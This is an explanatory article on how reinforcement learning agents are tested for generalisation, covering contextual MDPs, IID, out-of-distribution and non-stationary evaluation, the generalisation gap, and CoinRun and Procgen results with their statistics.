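# How reinforcement learning is tested on new environments: IID, out-of-distribution and non-stationary evaluation

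## Environments as samples, and three ways to relate training to testing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the *agent*, acts in an *environment*, such as a computer game, a simulated robot or a website with visitors. It receives a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Biedenkapp (2026) lists several successes in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, including playing Atari games, steering stratospheric balloons and controlling fusion plasmas with magnets.

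For a long time, researchers mostly tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with supervised learning, where researchers train a program on labelled examples and test it on examples they held back. Agents trained in only one environment often do badly when it changes slightly, and some fail when only the random seed changes.

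A fairer test puts the agent in an environment that is new to it, which can happen in several ways. If the test environments come from the same source as the training environments, the test is IID (short for "independent and identically distributed", a term from statistics). If they come from a different source, the test is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). If the environment changes while the agent is acting in it, the environment is *non-stationary*. Defining these differences exactly requires some notation. The example will be a wheeled robot that carries crates across a warehouse.

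### One environment

At each time step the robot is in some *state* s, which consists of its position, heading and speed. It takes an *action* a, here the torque on each wheel motor. The environment then produces a new state s′ and a *reward*, such as the distance gained towards the loading dock minus a penalty for hitting anything. The *policy* π is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. One delivery is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many papers give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

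A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier history doesn't help predict it. A robot's sensors rarely show it everything, though. If the agent receives the output of an observation function instead of the state itself, the process is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. Memory then becomes useful, because earlier observations can supply information missing from the current one.

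### A family of environments

The description so far omits the floor and the crate, but both affect how quickly the robot can stop. From two metres per second, a robot that brakes as hard as its grip allows needs about a quarter of a metre to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, half a metre at 0.4 and two metres at 0.1. A heavy crate can lengthen these distances because the motors' braking force is limited. Each combination of friction and load therefore has its own transition function, which makes it a separate MDP. The pair c = (friction, load) is the *context*. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) include friction and payload among their examples in *Contextualize Me*. They also built CARL, a library of standard test environments in which researchers can set such quantities directly.

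In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the contextual MDP, which consists of a set of contexts and a function that assigns an MDP to each one. All the MDPs share the same states and actions. Their motivating example was a website whose visitors differ in age, gender, location and device, information that is often unavailable to the site. They decided against including the context in the state because a visitor's age, for example, does not change during a visit. The enlarged process would therefore split into separate chains with no transitions between them, and they thought the model would lose generalising power.

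*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) includes the context in the state anyway, and Kirk and colleagues later did the same. The full state is the pair (s, c), and the probability of moving from (s, c) to (s′, c′) is zero whenever c′ differs from c, which keeps the environments separate. Hallak's disconnected chains are these individual environments, called *levels* in games. This formulation turns the whole family of environments into a single process, so the extensive theory of partial observability applies to an agent that cannot see c. Kirk and colleagues let the context affect the rewards, transitions, starting states and observations, but not the set of actions. In many games, the context is a random seed from which a program builds the level.

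They also attach a probability distribution p(c) to the contexts. Hallak and colleagues had allowed the environment to pick contexts at random, adversarially or in any other way, which suited their purpose. But a distribution is needed to tell IID from OOD testing, because an IID test draws its contexts from the same distribution as training. For the robot, let p be uniform, with friction from 0.4 to 0.8 and load from 0 to 50 kg, drawn independently.

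If a robot's wheels slip by a slightly different amount at every step, that randomness belongs to the transition function, not the context. A simulator could fix such noise with a seed, but Kirk and colleagues keep it out of the context because nobody can fix it in the real world. A robot that makes ten thousand deliveries with one load on one floor has therefore completed ten thousand episodes but seen only one context.

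### Training on some contexts, testing on others

Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c. The expected return over a distribution p is then the average

J(π, p) = E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p.

To train on only part of the family, Kirk and colleagues restrict it to a subset of contexts. They set the probability of every other context to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If all level seeds are equally likely, each of n training seeds then has probability 1/n. Rescaling doesn't work for n sampled values of a continuous quantity such as friction, because each value has probability zero, so researchers usually give each sampled context a weight of 1/n.

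They call the resulting problem *zero-shot policy transfer*, a name they take from earlier work. It consists of a contextual MDP, a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The learner interacts with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps or episodes and then outputs a policy, whose score is its expected return on the test contexts. The policy isn't trained on the test contexts, but it may use memory within an episode, since the score covers one episode. For example, a robot may brake gently at the start of a delivery, find that the floor is slippery and drive more carefully for the rest of the trip, but it may not carry that information into the next delivery.

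Kirk and colleagues defend this seemingly severe restriction on practical grounds. The algorithms they surveyed were often too unsafe or needed too much data to learn during deployment. An audited policy also has to be audited again after every update, which gets expensive. They concede that a real deployment will probably allow some relaxation, but argue that even a policy that will keep learning has to perform decently from the start.

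In one variant of the problem, the learner can choose how often it visits each training context but cannot add new ones. Robotics researchers often act earlier, widening p itself by randomising mass, friction or motor strength in the simulator. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) treats this practice, called *domain randomisation*, as a choice of training distribution.

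### The relations in one notation

| Relation | Training | Test | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | one context c₁ | c₁ again | one floor and one load throughout |
| IID | c₁, …, cₙ drawn from p | p | 20 pairs from the warehouse's range, then the whole range |
| OOD | c₁, …, cₙ drawn from p | q, different from p | the same 20 pairs, then wet floors with friction 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Non-stationary | the distribution pₜ, or the context cₜ itself, varies with time t | performance while it varies | tyres wear down over months; oil spills in mid-delivery |

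It is easy to read too much into "IID". The term describes how the contexts came about, as independent draws from p, and Procgen, a suite of games in which agents usually train on 200 sampled levels and face the full range at test, is a standard instance. The agent does not train on p. It trains on the *empirical distribution*, call it p̂, which puts weight 1/n on each context that happened to turn up, and it maximises

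J(π, p̂) = (1/n) · [R(π, c₁) + … + R(π, cₙ)].

For small n, the two distributions can differ considerably. The slipperiest eighth of the robot's friction range combined with the heaviest fifth of its loads makes up one fortieth of p, and twenty independent draws miss this corner completely about 60% of the time. Friction and load are independent under p, but a correlation of 0.2 or -0.2 is not unusual among twenty sampled pairs, and a policy can learn it as if it held for warehouses in general.

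Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, write down both averages and observe that, after training on a limited number of contexts, the average over the training set is typically far higher than the average over the test distribution, even when the training contexts came from that distribution. Part of the reason is statistical. J(π, p̂) is an unbiased estimate of J(π, p) for a policy chosen before the contexts are drawn, but the trained policy was selected because it does well on these n contexts. If training finds the exact maximum, the trained policy's training score, averaged over possible draws, is at least the best score that any single policy can reach under p. Its own score under p cannot exceed that best score, so the expected difference is zero or positive in any environment.

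The inequality doesn't specify how large the difference is. Ghosh and colleagues argue that it can be severe, because a standard method that solves the "empirical MDP" of the training contexts can produce a policy arbitrarily far from the best one for new contexts from the same distribution. An agent can therefore fail an IID test even when the distribution hasn't shifted.

Papers differ on whether the test may include the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues define the Procgen test over all seeds, including the training seeds. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) keeps the training, in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets disjoint. The choice hardly affects the score when the context is continuous or the pool of seeds is very large.

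Researchers also define OOD differently. *Rethinking the Suitability* counts any difference between the training and evaluation distributions. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) considers a narrower setting, in which the two distributions have different supports, meaning that they cover different sets of contexts. The robot example shows why this distinction matters. If most loads before Christmas are close to 50 kg, the distribution has shifted, but every context in it was already possible under p, so anyone who knows the robot's return at each load can calculate the new average by reweighting the old results. But reweighting results from dry floors can't give the score on wet ones. Researchers also use finer terms, such as interpolation within the trained range and extrapolation beyond it.

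Whether a test is IID or OOD depends on how its contexts were drawn, which cannot be determined from the contexts alone. A test floor with friction 0.35 is not among the robot's twenty training pairs, and almost no test floor with friction 0.6 is either. We can call the first OOD and not the second only because someone specified the distribution p beforehand. If nobody did, as with a handful of real warehouses, the IID claim is an assumption about how those warehouses were sampled.

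### When the context moves

Both IID and OOD tests compare two fixed distributions. In a non-stationary environment, the transition function Tₜ(s′|s, a) changes over time, either slowly or suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) gives mechanical wear in a robot as an example of slow drift from one episode to the next. Its example of sudden change comes from digital marketing, where a burst of media coverage changes what people think of a product.

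A contextual MDP can handle a context that changes between episodes if pₜ replaces p, but not one that changes within an episode, because the definition gives such a change probability zero. Biedenkapp considers a fixed context a poor match for the real world and gives two counterexamples: a robot that leaves a paved path for the grass to let a pedestrian pass, and a battery that runs down as the robot works. Unlike the presence of grass, the battery level depends partly on what the robot does. A distribution over battery levels therefore depends on the policy, and no one can specify it before the policy exists.

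Whether an environment is non-stationary depends partly on how its state is defined. If the floor dries according to a fixed rule, including its dampness in the state makes the transition probabilities constant, so the environment is stationary, although the robot may not observe the dampness. This explains why memory helps in both settings. Redefining the state is less useful when nobody knows the rule, or when the change happens only once and the agent has had no chance to learn it.

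Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish OOD from non-stationary changes by when they happen. An OOD change happens between training and deployment, while a non-stationary change happens during interaction. An agent can face both, as when the robot moves from its dry warehouse to a wet yard that then dries over the afternoon. They add that neither term specifies what changed. A different floor alters the transitions and a dirty camera alters the observations, and a robot that copes with one may fail with the other.

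A zero-shot test gives a finished policy a single score, J(π, q). When the environment keeps changing, the score depends on when researchers measure it, and the test also measures *adaptation*, meaning improvement through new experience after a change. Researchers then often add up losses over time, for example as regret, the reward lost compared with some ideal behaviour.

### The generalisation gap

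For tests of a finished policy, many papers report the *generalisation gap* next to the test score:

gap(π) = J(π, training contexts) − J(π, test contexts).

Kirk and colleagues think the gap between training and test performance can be useful when choosing a method to deploy. Benchmark tasks seldom resemble the eventual application, so someone about to deploy a policy may prefer a method with a lower test score and a small gap, expecting its performance to hold up more predictably. Kirk and colleagues also point out two problems with using the gap as a measure of success.

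A robot that spins its wheels at random does about as badly on the training floors as on any others, so its generalisation gap is about zero, which by this measure is near-perfect generalisation. Because the gap is only the difference between training and test scores, a method can also shrink it by getting worse in training while its test score stays the same.

The other failing appears when the test set is easier than the training set. Splitting the gap of an OOD test in two makes this visible:

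J(π, p̂) − J(π, q) = [J(π, p̂) − J(π, p)] + [J(π, p) − J(π, q)].

The first bracket is the loss from having seen only n contexts, and the second is the effect of moving from p to q. Suppose the robot averages 80 points on its twenty training pairs and 65 over the whole of p, so it has lost 15 points to its small sample. If the test distribution q consists of dry floors and light crates, the robot may well average 80 there too. The reported gap is then 0, the sum of 15 and −15, which hides the loss from the small sample. With a harder q, a reader who sees only the reported gap could attribute all of it to the shift, although the small sample caused part of it. An OOD result is much easier to interpret alongside an IID result from the same policy.

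Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as an additional measure for breaking ties or informing users who need assurance. Benjamins and colleagues propose the *optimality gap*, which is the best achievable return in each context minus the policy's return there, averaged over the target distribution. This fixes both problems, since a random policy falls far short of the best return, and an easy context raises the best return along with the policy's. Calculating the optimality gap requires knowing the best return. When it is unknown, they train a separate specialist on each context and use its return instead, though the specialist may also fall short of the best.

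One experiment used CartPole, a simple task in which a cart has to balance a pole. It compared one general agent trained on 64 pole lengths with 64 specialists trained on one length each. The general agent scored at least 30 reward points lower than the specialists and completed around 40% fewer episodes. Because every test used a pole length from training, the gap measures how much performance is lost when one policy has to handle all 64 lengths, not the effect of unfamiliar poles. The general agent was also not told the pole length.

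### When the policy can see the context

Whether the agent sees c is a separate choice from where the test contexts come from. The policy is π(a|s) if the context is *hidden* and π(a|s, c) if it is *observed*. The robot would observe its context if it received the crate's weight from a scale and a friction reading for the floor.

When the robot is half a metre from the dock and moving at two metres per second, it has to brake immediately if friction is 0.4, but can keep its speed for another quarter of a metre if friction is 0.8. A policy that sees only position and speed, and has no memory, must treat the two cases alike. Benjamins and colleagues use conflicts of this kind to prove that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the context is among its inputs. Without that input, the best available policy is a compromise. Here it would probably brake early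 everywhere, which is safe on slick floors but unnecessarily slow on floors with more grip. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) reports much the same pattern from earlier experiments, in which agents that trained across many contexts without seeing them tended to become robust without solving every environment optimally.

In an extreme case from Biedenkapp, the context c is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point when the two differ. If both contexts are equally likely, an agent that cannot see c expects half a point from its first action whatever it does, while one that can see c earns the full point. In a longer episode, an agent with memory would quickly do as well as one that sees c, because the first reward reveals c. This is why zero-shot transfer allows policies with memory, and it suggests a middle course between hiding the context and showing it. *Out-of-Distribution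 Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), which trains a racing policy for unseen vehicles, makes the context available in training and hides it at test, so the agent must infer it, for instance from its recent interactions. An expert policy that always has access to the context serves as a comparison.

The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists, but not that training will find one. When Benjamins and colleagues appended the context to the agent's observations, a simulated walker in fluids of varying viscosity learned faster and more stably and reached a higher final score. On a pendulum of varying length, the same change did not meaningfully affect average performance, and the agent without the context did far better on part of the test set.

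Seeing the context does not remove the problem of the small sample either. A robot that can read friction and load has still practised on only twenty pairs of values, and has to guess how to drive at the twenty-first. How good the guess can be depends on whether similar context values mean similar environments. With friction they do, so the right braking distance at 0.55 lies between those at 0.5 and 0.6. Level seeds have no such structure. Level 4,001 need not resemble level 4,000, so an agent learns nothing from the seed about a level it has never played.

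## From testing on the training environment to held-out levels, up to 2020

In the 2010s, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as policies, relied heavily on two collections of environments. The Arcade Learning Environment contains several dozen games for the Atari 2600 console. The other collection, which runs on the MuJoCo physics engine, consists of simulated robots that walk, hop or reach for things. Researchers used singleton evaluation for both, training a new agent for each game or robot. Atari tests showed whether one learning algorithm could master many games, but no agent had to play a game it hadn't practised.

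Researchers had some reasons for testing agents in the environment they were trained on. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the formal problem has no separate test phase, since the goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) write in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* that few researchers tested policies under new conditions partly because it was difficult to find a good policy at all. "Generalisation" also traditionally meant coping with unfamiliar states in a single MDP, according to Kirk and colleagues. An Atari agent does that all the time, because it keeps meeting screens it has never seen.

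Whiteson and colleagues had warned about the practice in 2011, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, and proposed using multiple environments to separate training from testing. Evaluation overfitting can happen without a neural network. A researcher who tries twenty learning rates on one game and reports the best result has fitted the method to that game. The score will probably overstate how well the method does elsewhere, and measuring by how much requires a held-out environment.

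Zhao and colleagues compared algorithms for controlling robots by their training return, as was customary, and then by their return after a change such as added noise or a different robot mass. Comparing training returns favoured algorithms whose policies generalised less well. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Ballas and Pineau used separate random seeds for training and testing, and found that agents generalised better when they trained on more seeds.

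### Noise as a substitute for a test set

Researchers noticed early that the emulated Atari console is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same game. A program called Brute exploits this by searching for a good sequence of actions and replaying it without using the screen image. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 report in which Brute beat the best learning method in 45 of 55 games. A high Atari score therefore did not prove that an agent had learned to react to what happened in the game.

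Researchers responded by adding randomness. Some had the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start, or had it take over partway through a person's game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommended *sticky actions*, where the environment repeats the agent's previous action, instead of executing the one it just chose, with probability ζ. At ζ = 0.25, the chance that twenty actions in a row are all executed as chosen is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong.

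Sticky actions work well against Brute, but they don't give the agent a new environment, because they add noise to the transitions without changing the context. An agent could still have memorized one game, as long as it had also learned what to do when its previous action was repeated.

### Agents that memorise mazes

To see whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues built a maze game with as many levels as they needed. The agent moves around a grid, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. The maximum total is 2.1 in every maze, and an agent that runs out of time loses a point. They drew separate pools of level seeds for training and testing, which makes this an IID test. During training, an extra copy of the agent repeatedly loaded the latest network and played the test levels without sending updates back. This gave them a test curve alongside the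 training curve, as is usual in supervised learning.

They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. On the simplest mazes, the best agents reached the maximum training reward of 2.1 in all four cases. But those with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 on the test mazes.

A second experiment measured how much the agents could memorise. For each object in a training level, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of the reward with probability one half. The level's seed determined which objects were flipped, so an object's reward could differ between mazes but stayed the same each time the agent returned to a given maze. An agent could do well only by recognising the maze and remembering its objects. Agents trained on up to 1,000 such levels still earned at least 2.0 in training, while those trained on 10,000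 earned 1.2. All of them scored below zero on test mazes with ordinary rewards.

The same kind of network could therefore reach a perfect training score either by memorizing a thousand arbitrary mazes or, when the rewards followed a consistent rule, by learning the rule.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether noise would have exposed the overfitting. They took agents trained without added noise and tested them on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. The scores stayed high, even for agents that failed on new mazes. At a wide range of stickiness levels, an agent trained on 10 mazes scored much like one trained on 10,000. A sticky action usually moves the agent only a short distance, and the network has also learned sensible actions for nearby positions. Adding the same noise during training didn't help much, since the agents still fitted randomly labelled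 mazes almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers should keep training and test levels apart even when the environment is noisy.

### Different versions of the same Atari game

Other researchers looked for unfamiliar test environments within the Atari games. Many cartridges offer several modes and difficulty settings, and each combination is called a *flavour* of the game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used 13 flavours of four games to test DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm known for its Atari results. Their agents sometimes struggled in flavours very similar to the one they had trained on. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, they also tracked how the agent overfitted during training. Penalising large network weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, both standard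 techniques in supervised learning, reduced the overfitting. Researchers had rarely used such techniques in deep reinforcement learning, where they had no visible benefit under singleton evaluation.

The game's designers chose the flavours, so the training and test flavours aren't random samples from a shared distribution p, and the test is closer to an OOD test than to an IID one. There are also too few flavours to show how performance improves as an agent sees more environments. *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* later trained an agent on several flavours of a game and then fine-tuned it on the remaining ones. This measures how well earlier training speeds up later learning, rather than zero-shot performance.

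### CoinRun

A better source of levels is *procedural generation*, where a program builds each level from a random seed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with levels generated this way. The character starts at the far left of the level and has to get past gaps, obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and its fixed position became important when other researchers later moved it. Touching an obstacle or reaching 1,000 steps ends the episode.

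Cobbe and colleagues compared nine sizes of training set. Eight had between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was effectively unlimited, with a new level in almost every episode, generated from one of 2³² possible seeds. They trained every agent for 256 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. They then tested each agent on unseen levels, with no further training, and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times with new training levels.

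Because all agents trained for the same number of steps, those with fewer levels played each one more often. The agent with unlimited levels played about two million episodes. If episodes were similar in length, an agent with 100 levels would have played each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times.

The experiment used two convolutional networks. The small one had three layers and had long been the usual choice for Atari, and the deeper one came from a system called IMPALA. The table shows the average percentage of levels solved.

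| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
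| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the small network, Cobbe and colleagues describe substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels and a noticeable amount even at 16,000. The gap between training and test performance is 33 points at 100 levels, 12 at 4,000 and just under 2 at 16,000. An agent trained on unlimited levels solves about 2.5 points more of the test levels than the agent trained on 16,000, so the gap at 16,000 slightly understates that agent's shortfall. Earlier work on transfer in reinforcement learning had used far fewer training environments.

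The deeper network does much better with the same levels. Its gap is already below 2 points at 4,000 levels. So the number of levels needed for CoinRun depends on the agent as well as the game.

The number of training levels needed to close the gap between training and held-out scores also depends heavily on the game. Cobbe and colleagues tested the deeper network, with added memory, in randomly generated mazes where the agent could see only a small part of the maze. Training on 16,000 levels still left a gap of 12 points, which didn't disappear until about 128,000 levels.

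### Procgen

One game is a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole field, so OpenAI, where the CoinRun researchers worked, followed CoinRun with a suite of 16 games called the Procgen Benchmark. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes the suite, which includes a harder version of CoinRun, mazes, shooting games and a game in which a fish eats smaller fish. In every game, the agent sees a small colour image and chooses among the same 15 actions.

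"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to small sets. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on held-out levels.

In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score. In supervised learning, adding data usually lowers the training score, since there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this rise in a harder variant of CoinRun with several coins and larger levels. The average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, fell to 10.4 with 1,600 and rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Presumably, the agent could score well on 100 levels by memorising them, while 1,600 were harder to memorise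 but still not varied enough for it to learn general skills well. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum because what the agent learns on easy levels helps it on harder ones.

The generalisation gap can also be misleading because it measures only the difference between the training and test scores, and a small training set can lower both. In some Procgen games, the gap with 500 training levels is small only because the agent does badly on both the training and test levels.

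In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues presented levels in a fixed order, as Atari games do. The agent always started on the same first level and moved on only after completing the current one. In most of the games, it became competent at the first several levels. But when they gave it levels in random order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The experiment shows how singleton evaluation could miss this weakness, though it doesn't prove that any particular Atari agent has it.

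#### The standard tests

Procgen has two difficulty settings, "easy" and "hard", and its creators recommend different amounts of training for each. The labels describe the whole distribution of levels, and both settings contain a wide range of individual levels.

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Approximate GPU time per game | 24 hours | 3 hours |
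| Test levels | the full distribution | the full distribution |

They chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalise at about that number. Agents need far more in most of the games, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement. For studies of learning speed, they recommend a separate test that trains and evaluates the agent on the full distribution of levels.

To combine the 16 games into one score, they rescale the return R in each game:

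normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_min is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is the highest possible score or an estimate of it. In some games, R_min greatly affects the normalised return. In the hard version of CoinRun, a coin is worth 10 points and the blind policy averages 5, so it reaches the coin about half the time. An agent that solves 60% of the levels has an average return of 6 and a normalised return of 0.2.

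### Does it help to let the agent explore first?

Zero-shot tests are arguably unfair to agents designed to learn quickly from new experience. In *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2020) tested one such agent, RL², which carries its memory from one episode to the next. They gave it two attempts at each level and scored the second, so it could use the first to find out where things were. They used Heist, a Procgen game about stealing a gem, and a version of CoinRun in which the coin could be at either end of the level.

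With enough training levels, RL² learned to search for the target in the first episode and go straight to it in the second. But much like an ordinary agent, it needed up to 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap, which was still large at the recommended 200 and 500 levels. The exploration strategy it learned from its training levels could also overfit to them. Alver and Precup could train only this one algorithm of its kind, in two games, so the result may not hold for others.

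### Three ways to divide the levels

In a purely procedural game, the researcher can choose only the seeds. Getting levels with wider gaps, for example, would require changing the program that generates them or sorting through its output. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that the only meaningful difference between test protocols for such games is the number of training levels, and they describe three possibilities.

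| Training levels | Test levels | What a good test score shows |
|---|---|---|
| One | The full distribution | The agent learned something general from a single example |
| A small random set | The full distribution | The agent can generalise from a limited sample |
| All except a few | The levels held back | The agent can learn the whole family without relying on memorised levels |

Training on one level is the hardest test, and Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark that did this with a purely procedural game. The agent may fail to learn even the training level. Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level in each of eight Procgen games, and PPO earned no reward on any of them in 200 million steps. Random exploration almost never reached the goal, so the agent had nothing to learn from. In normal training, easier levels help the agent start learning.

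A small random set of training levels is the most informative choice for studying IID generalisation, and Procgen recommends it. A set is small in this sense if an agent could do well on its levels and badly on the rest. CoinRun's set of 16,000 levels was only just small enough for the simpler network.

An agent can hardly memorise the levels when nearly all of them are available for training. Researchers commonly use this setup with MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds, and the NetHack Learning Environment, based on a complex dungeon game. Kirk and colleagues consider it a weak test of generalisation because it mostly measures how well the agent learns from varied experience. They still think it should replace singleton evaluation as the default throughout reinforcement learning. It takes little effort and is closer to most real uses than a test on the training environment.

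Cobbe and colleagues also note that when CoinRun levels are unlimited, almost every training level is new, so the learning curve already measures performance on unfamiliar levels. However, they warn that faster learning in this setting doesn't always mean better generalisation from a limited set. For example, a well-chosen learning rate may speed up training without helping the agent generalise from 500 levels.

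### Context efficiency

Let S(n) be a method's expected test score after training on n randomly drawn levels, averaged over possible draws and training runs. Testing a method after training on 500 levels estimates S(n) at only one value of n. One method is more *context-efficient* than another if it reaches the same expected score with a smaller n. Kirk and colleagues introduce the idea by analogy with sample efficiency, which concerns the number of training steps. The distinction matters because more steps on the same levels give the agent more practice but little more variety.

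The CoinRun results show why the whole curve is useful. To solve 84% of the test levels, the small network needs about 8,000 training levels and the deeper one needs about 1,000, so by this measure the deeper network is eight times as context-efficient. But with 100 training levels, their test scores are practically identical, and a researcher who had tested only there would have concluded that the choice of network made no difference. One who had tested only with 500 would have seen a difference of 10 percentage points, but not how many more training levels the small network needed to match the deeper one.

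Each curve also depends on the amount of training. On the CoinRun variant with several coins, agents trained on unlimited levels had an average score of 16 after two billion steps, but reached 20 after about six billion. Longer training could therefore have changed the shape of the curve, especially for large training sets. A fair comparison of context efficiency has to give both methods the same number of steps or train both until they stop improving.

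The main drawback is the amount of compute required. With five set sizes and five runs for each, one hard Procgen game would take about 600 GPU-hours at the rate Cobbe and colleagues report, and all 16 games would take about 9,600. They recommend the single test at 500 levels because repeating the full experiment for every new method would be impractical.

### How precise is a held-out score?

Suppose an agent plays 200 held-out levels once each and solves 60% of them. If the levels are independent draws, the standard error is

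√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 53% to 67%. If another agent solves 66% of a different 200 levels, the difference of 6 points has a standard error of 4.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Testing both agents on the same levels usually gives a more precise comparison, since an unusually hard set affects both.

Playing the same 200 levels ten times doesn't produce 2,000 independent results. If qᵢ is the agent's probability of solving level i, the variance of the average over n levels with m attempts at each is

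Var(q)/n + E[q(1 − q)]/(nm).

More attempts at each level reduce only the second term. Procgen's games are deterministic, so if the agent always chooses the same action in the same situation, it will either solve a given level every time or never solve it. The second term is then zero, and repeated attempts are useless. New seeds are easy to generate, so it makes more sense to use a new level for every test episode.

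So far, the calculation treats the agent as fixed. The 3.5 points cover the variation from the random choice of test levels, but a different set of training levels would have produced a different agent. The training run adds further variation, because the network starts with random weights and the agent explores at random. A comparison of two training methods needs to account for variation from the test levels, the training levels and the training run.

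In CoinRun, results varied more between training runs than the choice of test levels could explain. With 1,000 training levels, the deeper network solved 84.8% of the test levels on average over five runs. Each agent was tested on 10,000 episodes, so the standard error from the choice of test levels was below 0.4 points, but the standard deviation across runs was 2.2 points. A 95% interval for the average, using the t-distribution, is about 84.8 ± 2.8. A researcher who had trained only one agent and considered only the test episodes would have reported ±0.7.

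Each of those five repetitions used new training levels, so the spread in results reflects differences in both the levels and the training runs. But when Cobbe and colleagues compared networks in more detail on 500 CoinRun levels, they used the same 500 for every run. The spread from those runs can't show whether the networks would have ranked differently if trained on another 500. Measuring that variation requires drawing a new training set for each run.

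Training takes a lot of computation, so most studies use only a few runs. The Procgen experiments usually had three or four. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argued that average scores from so few runs can lead to wrong conclusions about which algorithm is better. They recommended reporting confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs within each game. They also recommended the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all scores, because a few extreme scores affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean. If all the runs trained on the same levels, however, the confidence interval doesn't include the variation that would come from training on different levels.

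Researchers can also overfit to a test set by using it to make decisions. If they choose the best of twenty learning rates by its score on held-out levels, that score is no longer an unbiased estimate of performance on new levels. Whiteson and colleagues warned about the same problem with a single environment. In supervised learning, researchers usually avoid it by making such choices on a validation set, separate from the training and test sets. With procedural generation, they need only another batch of seeds to create one.

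### Practice after Procgen

Held-out levels remained in use well after 2020. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) plots training and test scores against the number of levels for four MiniGrid tasks, and reproduces the original benchmark's curves for two Procgen games. It also reports that when recorded demonstrations were used to help train agents, their variety mattered more than their quality in these two games. Some recent studies, such as *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* (2026), add a separate OOD test.

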